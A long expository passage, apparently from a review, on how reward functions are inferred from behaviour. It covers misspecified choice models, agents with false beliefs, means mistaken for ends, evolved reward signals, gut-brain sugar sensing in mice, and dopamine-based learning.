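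If the observer only needs the best policies, the Boltzmann version tolerates much more error in the assumed model of choice. It works for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. For example, if an agent takes the better of two actions 95% of the time, however much better it is, the observer infers a value gap of 2.94 in every state. The observer gets the sizes of the gaps wrong but still identifies the better action. The biscuit eater violates the condition because it usually chooses the biscuit, even though cake tomorrow is better under the exponential discounting that the observer assumes.

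The optimality model tolerates no error by either standard. Suppose two bottles are equally good and the animal drinks only from the left one out of habit. The model assumes that an agent uses all its best options, so the observer concludes that the right bottle is worse. The test is strict because it counts any mistake about any possible reward as a failure. In the mazes, treating noise-free hyperbolic discounters as optimal still led to 96% of the available reward.

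### Small errors with large effects

A slightly wrong model of how the agent chooses can give a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a model with small errors in the policy is sure to give a nearly correct reward only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. They also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward meets this condition, if the observer compares rewards by the policies they favour.

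The problem arises when an agent is nearly indifferent between its options. A softmax animal with $\lambda = 1$ chooses the left bottle 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the right, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the animal's apparent preference. If the gap is 1, the animal chooses the better bottle 73% of the time, and an observer who records 72% infers a gap of 0.94, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely.

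Hong and Bhatia (2022) also report a mixed result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Small biases chosen to do the most damage can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

A wrong discount factor is also dangerous because a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly can lead an agent to act differently. In the two-state example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 and the observer believes it is 0.51. Under 0.51, the reward with $v(A) = 0$ and $v(B) = 500$ fits perfectly, as does the reward for any other $v$. Under 0.5, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each step that ends in B carries a leftover penalty of 0.01 × 500 = 5. An agent that optimised this reward would stay in A, although the demonstrator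 leaves A 80% of the time.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can have such effects if actions affect what happens next. This holds for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all the standard ones. They prove the same for a small error in the observer's transition law, for every model in which redistributing reward over next states leaves behaviour unchanged.

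Like the theorem about the sticky nozzle, these results depend on extreme rewards. With $v(B) = 2$ instead of 500, the leftover penalty is 0.02, too small to matter here.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

The theorems cover worst cases. To see what happens in more ordinary ones, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biases. They started from the equation that an optimal agent's values satisfy,

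$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

and changed one part at a time. Their agents might choose noisily instead of taking the maximum, feel losses more than gains, care about the best moment instead of the total, or plan only a few steps ahead. Others misjudged the transition probabilities.

Experimenters know the true reward in a simulation, but not in an experiment with people. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem, because their answers may be biased too.

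In 20 random environments, an observer who assumed softmax behaviour often inferred the rewards of biased agents very badly, sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. The observer concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

This looks worse than what Shah and colleagues found when they treated noise-free biased agents as optimal, perhaps partly because the two teams measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured how well a planner performed using the inferred reward, and it can perform very well even if many details of that reward are wrong. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the observer assigned to the true reward, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

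The observer didn't need a perfect model of how the agent chooses. It often got much better results by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or one form of short-sightedness when the agent had another, than by assuming softmax behaviour.

An observer with the right model could often learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one. Every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses had this effect at some strength. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and otherwise merged. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about half of the information needed to tell the four rewards apart, while the far-sighted driver's provided almost none.

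An expert can appear biased only because the records are incomplete. For example, a doctor may choose an unusual treatment because of something they saw but nobody wrote down. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such gaps can make near-optimal experts look irrational and lead to misleading rewards. They compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

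### Limiting the errors without explaining them

An observer who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes demonstrators make may still be able to bound how much reward those mistakes lose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a limit $\epsilon$ on how much reward they lose compared with an optimal agent, and keep every reward function that satisfies all the limits.

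Suppose a demonstrator chooses between sugar water and plain water, with the two rewards scaled so that neither is negative and they add up to 1. If the demonstrator chooses sugar water 70% of the time and loses at most 0.3 on average compared with always choosing the better drink, sugar water must be worth at least 0.29. If it were worth less, choosing it that often would lose more than 0.3. If a second demonstrator chooses sugar water 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05, the minimum rises to 0.47. Plain water could still be better, but only slightly.

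Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and its limit is small, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. They prove a similar guarantee without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact limit and behaves in a way that rules that reward out.

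They also construct cases in which two standard methods have a fixed error even though their own bound is arbitrarily close to zero. One method uses maximum entropy with a different temperature for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. The maximum-entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A tight limit rules out the animal that prefers plain water but always drinks sugar water, because that animal loses as much as it can. But the observer can't infer the limit from the behaviour, since how much a demonstrator loses depends on the unknown reward. If the limit is too low, the observer will discard the true reward. The demonstrators' results on similar tasks with known rewards would be a safer source for the limit,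 provided the demonstrators do no worse on the new tasks.

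## What happens if the agent is mistaken about how the world works?

An agent can plan flawlessly and still act against its own interests if the transition law it believes in is wrong. It has usually inferred that law from its own limited experience. Suppose a shortcut fails 5% of the time, but a walker who has tried it twice and failed once now thinks it fails half the time. About one in ten people who try such a shortcut twice will fail exactly once. A walker who then avoids the shortcut will rarely find out that the estimate was wrong.

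Most inference methods assume that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists call this assumption "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. It is convenient because the observer can then estimate what people believe by counting what happens after each action.

### How a false belief becomes a false reward

Let $p$ be the real transition law, written as $T$ earlier, and let $\hat p$ be the law the agent believes in. A softmax agent with reward $r$ chooses according to

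$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where $V$ is the value the agent expects, given its beliefs. An observer who assumes the real law subtracts the wrong future from $Q$ and gets

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right] V(s')$$

The last term is the error. Every other reward the observer could infer from the same behaviour differs from this one only by potential shaping.

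Suppose that arriving is worth 10 to the walker, failing is worth −10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the shortcut itself has a reward of 0. The walker expects the shortcut to be worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0, but under the real probabilities it is worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) = 8.1. The long way round always leads to the destination but has a reward of −6 because of the effort, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the walker takes the long way round 95% of the time. An observer who knows the reward of the long way, and assumes the walker knows the real probabilities, concludes that the walker dislikes the shortcut itself and gives it a reward of −8.1.

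The error of 8.1 is the product of the discount factor (0.9), how far the walker misjudges the probability (0.45), and the difference in value between arriving and failing (20). Because the error scales with the stakes, a large misjudgement can do little harm and a tiny one can do a lot. If the walker put the chance of a fatal fall at one in a thousand when it was really one in a million, and dying was 9,000 worse than arriving, the error would again be about 8.1.

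Watching more walks won't reveal the mistake, since the false reward fits them perfectly, but telling the walker the real failure rate might. A walker who was mistaken and believes the correction will start taking the shortcut 99% of the time, whereas one who knew the rate all along and really dislikes the shortcut will still take it only 5% of the time. The difference also affects how to help, because information is what the mistaken walker needs but won't help one who dislikes the shortcut and needs another path.

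### Changing what people believe

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial that changed people's beliefs about a simple world but kept the goal the same. The 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes.

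Every participant first saw both a grassy and an icy landscape. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of the landscapes, followed by one of two descriptions to read. One description said the ground was stable and the edges were safe, and the other said the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

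They then gave three kinds of feedback:

- choosing the better of two routes;
- correcting a proposed route by dragging points on it;
- interrupting a proposed route with up to five obstacles, each of which made Elfie plan again from there.

Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by whether it was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of reading that the ground was safe instead of slippery. Negative numbers mean less perceived risk, or feedback closer to the best routes for stable ground.

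| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect on feedback through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining effect on feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The description shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in both landscapes. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of that shift on grass and a third on ice, though the difference between the landscapes could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect through perceived risk exclude zero on both grass (−0.92 to −0.29) and ice (−0.55 to −0.15). The three kinds of feedback showed no detectable difference, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem.

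Because the descriptions were random, the trial is good evidence that they changed the feedback. It is less certain how much of the change came from changed beliefs. A single five-point rating may miss part of what people believed, and some participants may have given the feedback they thought the text was meant to elicit, although it described the ground and didn't recommend a route. The descriptions were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues did not infer a reward from the feedback, so the trial doesn't measure how wrong such a reward would be.

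Letting people watch the results might correct some false beliefs, but a cautious person may never allow the attempt that would prove them wrong. People can also be mistaken about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose that people's preferences depend on what they think the agent in training is capable of (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025). Lang and Forré want to model what human raters believe an AI system did (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

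### Means mistaken for ends

Expectations about the future can distort an inferred reward even when they are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them to stay healthy. In the second case, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

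Methods that learn a reward from comparisons of trajectory fragments usually assume that people care only about the reward collected within each fragment, but people also care about the state a fragment ends in. For example, a chess player may prefer a fragment in which White captures a queen only because they want White to win. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make the common method mistake value for reward. If people judge single steps by the reward so far plus the value of the state they end in, and unlimited comparisons link all the states, the method infers a reward equal to the value function plus a constant.

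This might seem harmless, or even useful, since it rewards the agent for making progress. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using an environment with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it usually fails.
- The means has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, but the agent then goes straight back to the common state.

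Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst result. Now suppose the inferred reward for the means is +1 instead of −1. A full round would earn 0.21 per step and staying at the means would earn 1, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward will go to the means and never leave.

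With these numbers, an inferred reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The agent collects the bonus for being in a promising state at every step it spends there, unlike with potential shaping.

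The theorem applies only to this environment, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real inferred rewards are such neat mixtures. They expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and some unrewarding step on the way to it is easy to repeat. Their best real example is a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who used a reward learned from people to train an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

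One solution is to include people's expectations in the behavioural model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people judge a fragment by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $V(s_T)$ is how much future reward they expect from the final state. The observer infers both $r$ and $V$, and $V$ doesn't have to be accurate.

The walker example shows why this can work. Suppose someone shows the walker two completed trips, one by the shortcut and one by the long way round. Both end at the destination, so the walker expects the same future after each. Because the outcomes are already known, the walker's false belief about how often the shortcut fails doesn't affect the comparison. The walker will prefer the shortcut because it saves 6 units of effort, and the observer will learn that the walker doesn't dislike the shortcut. If the walker were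 choosing a route in advance, the choice would depend on both the belief and the reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if $r$ and $V$ together fit all of a person's preferences between fragments, then $r$ ranks possible futures as the person does. Their proof assumes that some reward function captures what the person wants, and that the person judges each fragment by imagining how it would continue under one fixed policy and transition law. It also assumes that the starting point stops mattering in the long run of that imagined future. This last assumption may not hold for a person who expects one mistake to ruin everything forever.

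### Working out what the agent believes

An observer who knows the reward can run the shortcut calculation backwards. Let $q$ be the failure rate that the walker believes in and $r$ the reward for the shortcut itself. The walker's preference for the long way round shows that the shortcut has a total value of 0, so

$$r + 0.9\,(10 - 20q) = 0$$

If the observer knows that $r$ is 0, then $q$ must be 0.5. If the observer assumes that $q$ is 0.05, then $r$ must be −8.1. Without either assumption, many other combinations fit just as well. For example, the walker might think the shortcut fails 80% of the time ($q = 0.8$) and enjoy taking it ($r = 5.4$).

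In sport, the rules come close to supplying the reward. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assume that a server values winning the service game at 1 and losing it at 0. The server can aim each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The task is to infer how likely the server thinks each serve is to land in, and how likely they think they are to win the rally if it does. A server who varies the direction, and almost always picks the one that seems best to them, must think that the directions are about equally good.

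In the ten pairings of elite men that Anderson and colleagues studied most closely, the servers' actual strategies were not as good as the best ones available. Rafael Nadal won 71% of service games against Novak Djokovic, but the best strategy for the estimated real probabilities would have won about 92%, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted. Small misjudgements can matter this much because of how tennis is scored. Raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises their share of games won from 50% to 62%.

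The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server plans. If Nadal was planning for the whole service game against Roger Federer, his serves make sense only if he was too pessimistic, with beliefs that imply winning 64% of those games when he actually won 79%. If he was planning only for the current point, the inferred beliefs imply 81%, and this model also fits the data better. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players' serve choices fall short of the best mainly because players misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they choose badly given what they believe.

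This conclusion depends on more than a known reward. Anderson and colleagues describe the beliefs with 32 numbers, which they fit to both the players' choices and the recorded results of the serves. In effect, they assume that players' beliefs are as close to the truth as their choices allow. A player who was also protecting a sore shoulder would appear to have false beliefs about some serves.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that infers a person's beliefs about how the world works from tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. In a simulated grid world, a standard maximum-entropy method failed to learn the reward when it assumed that the demonstrator knew the real transition law, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. In a study of 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game,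 the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

Reddy and colleagues found that one task with a known reward may not be enough. If the shortcut could end in three places instead of two, the walker's choice would give one equation for two unknown probabilities. A second task, in which the three places had different values, would give another. The method therefore assumes that people's beliefs stay the same from task to task, and that people choose by a softmax rule given those beliefs. It can also restrict the beliefs to confusions between real actions, such as thinking that the left button does what the right one does.

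Inferring the reward and the beliefs together is harder. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, the beliefs add 39,600 unknowns to the 400 rewards, while the policy still supplies only 300 numbers. According to Shaheen and colleagues, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang published a method for joint inference in 2020 and showed that ignoring false beliefs can make the inferred preferences the opposite of the true ones. By the error formula, a walker who enjoys the shortcut by 2 but has the same false belief and expects the same values would seem to dislike it by 6.1.

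The observer needs more than the behaviour to decide how much of it to attribute to the agent's beliefs and how much to its reward. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. For the walker, a prior that strongly favours accurate beliefs leads back to the dislike of 8.1, while a looser one allows for a false belief. The observer can choose a reasonable prior if they know how much experience the agent has had, but they can't tell from the walks whether it is right.

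Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, which can't say what they believe. In an approach called inverse rational control, they assume that an animal acts rationally given its own, possibly wrong, model of the task, then look for the model and rewards that best explain its behaviour. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* similarly treats people who follow a moving target with a computer mouse as optimal, given how well they see, how much they dislike effort and how they think the target moves. The experimenters control the target, so they know how it really moves and can estimate how far each person's model differs from the truth.

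*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* applies a similar idea to rats that chose between two options whose chances of reward sometimes changed suddenly. The rats were slow to switch to the better option. From their choices, the method estimates what each rat believed the chances were, and how confident and curious it was at each moment. This requires a specific model of how rats update their beliefs and weigh reward against curiosity. The method recovered the right values for simulated animals, but the simulations used that same model, so they can't show whether real rats follow it.

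## Do animals' and people's own reward signals track what they evolved to detect?

Evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but a genome can attach reward only to things the body can sense, such as a sweet taste or a full stomach. Whether these things go together with survival and reproduction depends on the animal's environment, so an observer can know exactly what an animal finds rewarding without knowing whether those rewards lead it to what it needs.

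### A spider out of sight

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this limit in *Reward Function Design* with the example of a big spider. Someone who sees the spider and someone who only knows that it is behind the sofa are in similar danger. The genome can build in a penalty for seeing a spider, because the sight produces a fairly predictable pattern in the eye, but not for believing that one is nearby, because no fixed pattern of sensation goes with that belief.

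If the penalty stopped whenever the spider was out of view, a person would feel relief on closing their eyes. Some unease might linger, since a hidden spider resembles a visible one, but with each moment without a penalty, the person would learn that hidden spiders are fine.

Byrnes's solution, which he thinks human brains use, is a second learning system that feeds into the reward signal. It learns to predict when the built-in detector will respond, using the person's thoughts as well as their senses. Thinking of a hidden spider has a lot in common with seeing a spider, so the predictor responds to both, and the brain delivers a real penalty even when the eyes are closed. Another of his examples of a reward that comes from thinking alone is the pleasure of realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. This fits the proposal but is weak evidence for it, since the pleasure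 could also come from expecting to benefit from the other person's good opinion.

The predictor brings its own errors, too. The penalty now follows what the person believes, and the spider may have left.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Even a genome that could reward fitness directly might do better to reward something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward function as a search problem with four ingredients:

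- a learner $A$, with whatever limits its memory and learning algorithm have;
- a set $R$ of reward functions that the learner could have;
- a distribution $P$ over the environments it might be born into;
- a fitness function $F$, which gives a score to a whole life history $h$.

The optimal reward function is the one that gives the learner the highest fitness on average:

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (A,\,r,\,M)}\left[F(h)\right]$$

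To score a candidate $r$, you draw an environment $M$, let the learner live there while it tries to collect as much $r$ as it can, and calculate the fitness $F$ of its life. You then average over many such lives. The learner never receives $F$.

The candidate rewards include the fitness-based reward, whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, but whether it does better depends on the learner.

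Singh and colleagues first tested 3,240 reward functions on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness went up by 1 at every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, with thirst lowering reward by 0.04 per step. Agents with a much stronger incentive to drink drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

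In another world, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. The smaller penalty led the agent to open boxes while they were still empty, so it was ready to get the food when it appeared.

The difference was largest in a follow-up experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, where Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. At the end of one corridor is a worm, which the bird can't see until it gets there. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. If the bird last took an action in its current place $c$ steps ago, the novelty of taking it again is $1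 - 1/c$.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that cares only about eating does far worse than one that cares about nothing because, when learning, it wrongly assumes that what it observes now is all it needs to know. After eating a worm, it expects food in the same place again and gets stuck. A strong liking for novelty keeps it moving from corridor to corridor. Potential shaping could not have fixed this, because the problem was the bird's best policy under its faulty model, and potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

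The advantage would disappear for a perfect learner. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by simply maximising its expected number of descendants. Goals like eating and sex are useful to agents that lack this understanding.

A reward signal can therefore differ from fitness without being a mistake. An observer who watched the bird and inferred that it mostly likes novelty would be right about its reward, but might never guess that its fitness depends on worms.

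These are small simulations, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on and set the rate at which the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The results therefore show that the best reward can look very different from fitness, but not how often this happened in evolution. Older evidence from real animals suggests that it did happen with curiosity. Monkeys work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Animals also keep exploring when food stops following, although the habit should fade if they had merely learned that exploring leads to food.

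The definition also implies that a good reward function may fail outside the environments in $P$, because it is good only on average over those environments. For an animal, they are the environments its ancestors lived in. A taste for sweetness, for example, evolved in environments without artificial sweeteners.

### Sweetness without sugar

The example of the animal with two bottles has so far included only one reward signal, sweetness on the tongue, which is meant to track calories. It is well established that the same taste receptor responds to both natural sugars and calorie-free sweeteners (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021, *Sweet Taste Is Complex*). If the tongue supplied the only signal, an animal would have no reason to prefer sugar to an equally sweet substitute.

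Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice one bottle of glucose, a simple sugar, and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at equally attractive concentrations. The mice first drank from both at similar rates, but their preference shifted within a day, and after two days they drank almost only from the glucose bottle. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch, although they couldn't taste either liquid as sweet.

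The second signal comes from the gut. Tan and colleagues found that neurons in the brainstem responded to glucose put directly into the intestine, but not to the sweetener. Cutting the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, abolished this response. In other mice, the researchers silenced the brainstem neurons that sugar activates. These mice still chose either sweet liquid over water, but they never learned to prefer glucose to sweetener. Silencing the sensory neurons of the vagus nerve also prevented the preference from forming.

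The gut signal thus partly corrects the one from the tongue. The correction is slow at first because the mouse has to learn which bottle brings the later signal. It is also incomplete, since mice still prefer sweetener to water when no sugar is available.

Mice that have learned to prefer sugar to sweetener still need a signal from the gut to maintain that preference. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) built a flexible optical fibre to shine light inside a mouse's intestine and switch off certain sensor cells in the gut wall. The mice already had a stable preference for table sugar over the sweetener sucralose. With the cells switched off, they took only 58.9% of their drink from the sugar bottle, compared with 90.8% for control mice under the same light. Their total intake stayed the same, and the preference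 returned once the light was off. Switching the cells on made mice drink more sweetener.

### Features that always occur together

None of this shows that the gut detects calories, because glucose differs from sweetener in several ways. When two features always occur together, experience can't show which one matters.

Suppose an animal tries to predict how much good a drink will do it from two features, sweetness $x_1$ and calories $x_2$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

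$$\text{benefit} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

If an animal has only ever drunk plain water or sugar water, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, and its prediction was always $(w_1 + w_2)\,x_1$. However many sips it takes, they can establish only that the two weights add up to 1, because an animal that gives all the credit to sweetness makes the same predictions for these drinks as one that gives it all to calories. The same limit applies to any learner, including a neural network trained on human judgements.

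A single drink of sweetener has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so its predicted benefit is $w_1$. If the drink turns out to have no benefit, $w_1$ must be 0.

Features that usually occur together sometimes separate naturally, but other things may change at the same time. For example, an unripe fruit is less sweet but may also be harder to digest, so an animal that feels ill after eating one hasn't learned much about sweetness. Someone who intervenes can change only one feature, or assign it at random so that it has no systematic connection with anything else.

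Still, an intervention can separate two features only if it changes one without the other. Swapping sugar for sweetener keeps the taste but removes everything that sugar does afterwards. Two of those later effects occur together with glucose, which a protein in the gut wall carries into the body and the body then burns for energy. Researchers can separate them with MDG, a glucose analogue that the same protein carries but the body can't burn, or with fructose, which the body burns but that protein doesn't carry.

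| Substance | Uses the gut's glucose transporter | Supplies energy | How mice responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Came to prefer it to sweetener |
| MDG | Yes | No | Came to prefer it to sweetener |
| Fructose | No | Yes | Developed no preference for it |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | Came to prefer glucose and MDG to it |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the gut signal responds to the sugar molecule itself and not to its calories. If so, a molecule that fits the gut's sugar transporter can trigger the signal without supplying calories, just as a molecule that fits the tongue's sweet receptor can taste sweet without supplying them.

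But glucose and MDG are not equally rewarding. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018) compared them directly in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*. Each mouse drank two flavours, both sweetened with the same amount of sucralose. A pump put glucose into its stomach while it drank one flavour and MDG while it drank the other. The researchers varied from mouse to mouse which flavour went with which substance, so a natural liking for one flavour could not explain the result.

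Before training, the mice took 43% of their licks from the flavour that would later bring glucose. After four sessions with each flavour, they took 92% from it, even though the pump was off during the test. When the researchers swapped the substances, preference for the flavour that now brought glucose rose from 8% to 78% after six more sessions. With a weaker solution, the preference for glucose was milder, at 67%, and the swap had no clear effect. Each of these groups had only six mice, but the effect at the higher concentration was large and appeared again in other mice.

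Zhang and colleagues also infused glucose and MDG into the vein that carries blood from the intestine to the liver. Glucose raised the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, but MDG didn't. This suggests another signal, which depends on the body's use of glucose and so tracks calories more closely than the gut signal does. Even this signal may not track energy in general, since it may not respond to fructose, which also supplies energy.

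### Which route the signal takes

Researchers disagree about how glucose signals reach the brain. According to the review *Learning of food preferences*, animals in several studies still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after their vagus nerve was cut below the diaphragm. But Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine activates the front of the cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

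Studies also conflict over where in the gut the sensing happens. Buchanan and colleagues cite experiments in which animals could no longer identify glucose when it bypassed the upper small intestine. But when Zhang and colleagues surgically bypassed the first part of the intestine in mice, the mice preferred the glucose flavour about as strongly (82%) as mice that had a sham operation (80%). If there are several routes, each could be enough in some tests and not in others, which might explain both disagreements.

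### From mice to people

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to people. Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026), in *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, review the evidence on children and find no consistent effect of sweeteners on appetite, how sweet children like their food, or what they choose to eat. They warn against using the mouse experiments to explain children's choices. In the strongest long-term trial they describe, 203 children aged 7 to 11 were assigned a daily drink with either sugar or sweeteners for 18 months. The two groups reported no clear difference in how full they felt. The children rated the sugary drink slightly higher for liking and wanting, as the mouse results would suggest, but a small difference in taste could also explain this.

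A signal can also track its immediate target well and still fail to serve fitness. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and eats more than 100 pounds today. A perfect calorie detector would not prevent this, since sugar does contain calories. Calories were only a proxy for fitness, and they were a better one when food was scarce.

### How the brain links a reward to its cause

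To prefer the sugar bottle, a mouse has to connect a signal from inside its body with the bottle it drank from earlier. Neuroscientists widely believe that dopamine drives this kind of learning, but they disagree about what dopamine signals.

On the standard account, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal expected and what it got:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

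Here $r$ is the reward just received, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the values the animal has learned for the previous state and the present one. A positive error raises $V(s)$, and a negative error lowers it. Suppose a tone always comes just before sugar water worth 1. At first the animal doesn't expect the sugar, so $\delta$ is 1 when it arrives. After enough repetitions the tone predicts the sugar, so $\delta$ is positive at the tone and about 0 when the sugar arrives. If the sugar then fails to arrive, $\delta$ is about −1.

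Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different account in 2022. On their view, the brain mainly looks backwards. Whenever a reward arrives, it checks what came before, and so learns how often a given cue precedes a reward. It then works out how often the cue leads to a reward by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

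The two probabilities can be very different. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten is followed by a reward, the backward probability is 100% and the forward probability is 10%. In this model, a burst of dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

The accounts differ on what should happen when rewards are far apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water, and varied the wait before the next tone. They counted how many trials it took before the mice licked in anticipation. The last column multiplies the wait by the number of trials.

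| Wait between trials | Trials needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of up to ten minutes between rewards, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they got in that time. Mice given a tenth as many rewards learned just as much. The pattern broke down with a one-hour wait, where it predicted that 1.3 trials would be enough. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the one-minute wait and after 3.6 with the ten-minute wait.

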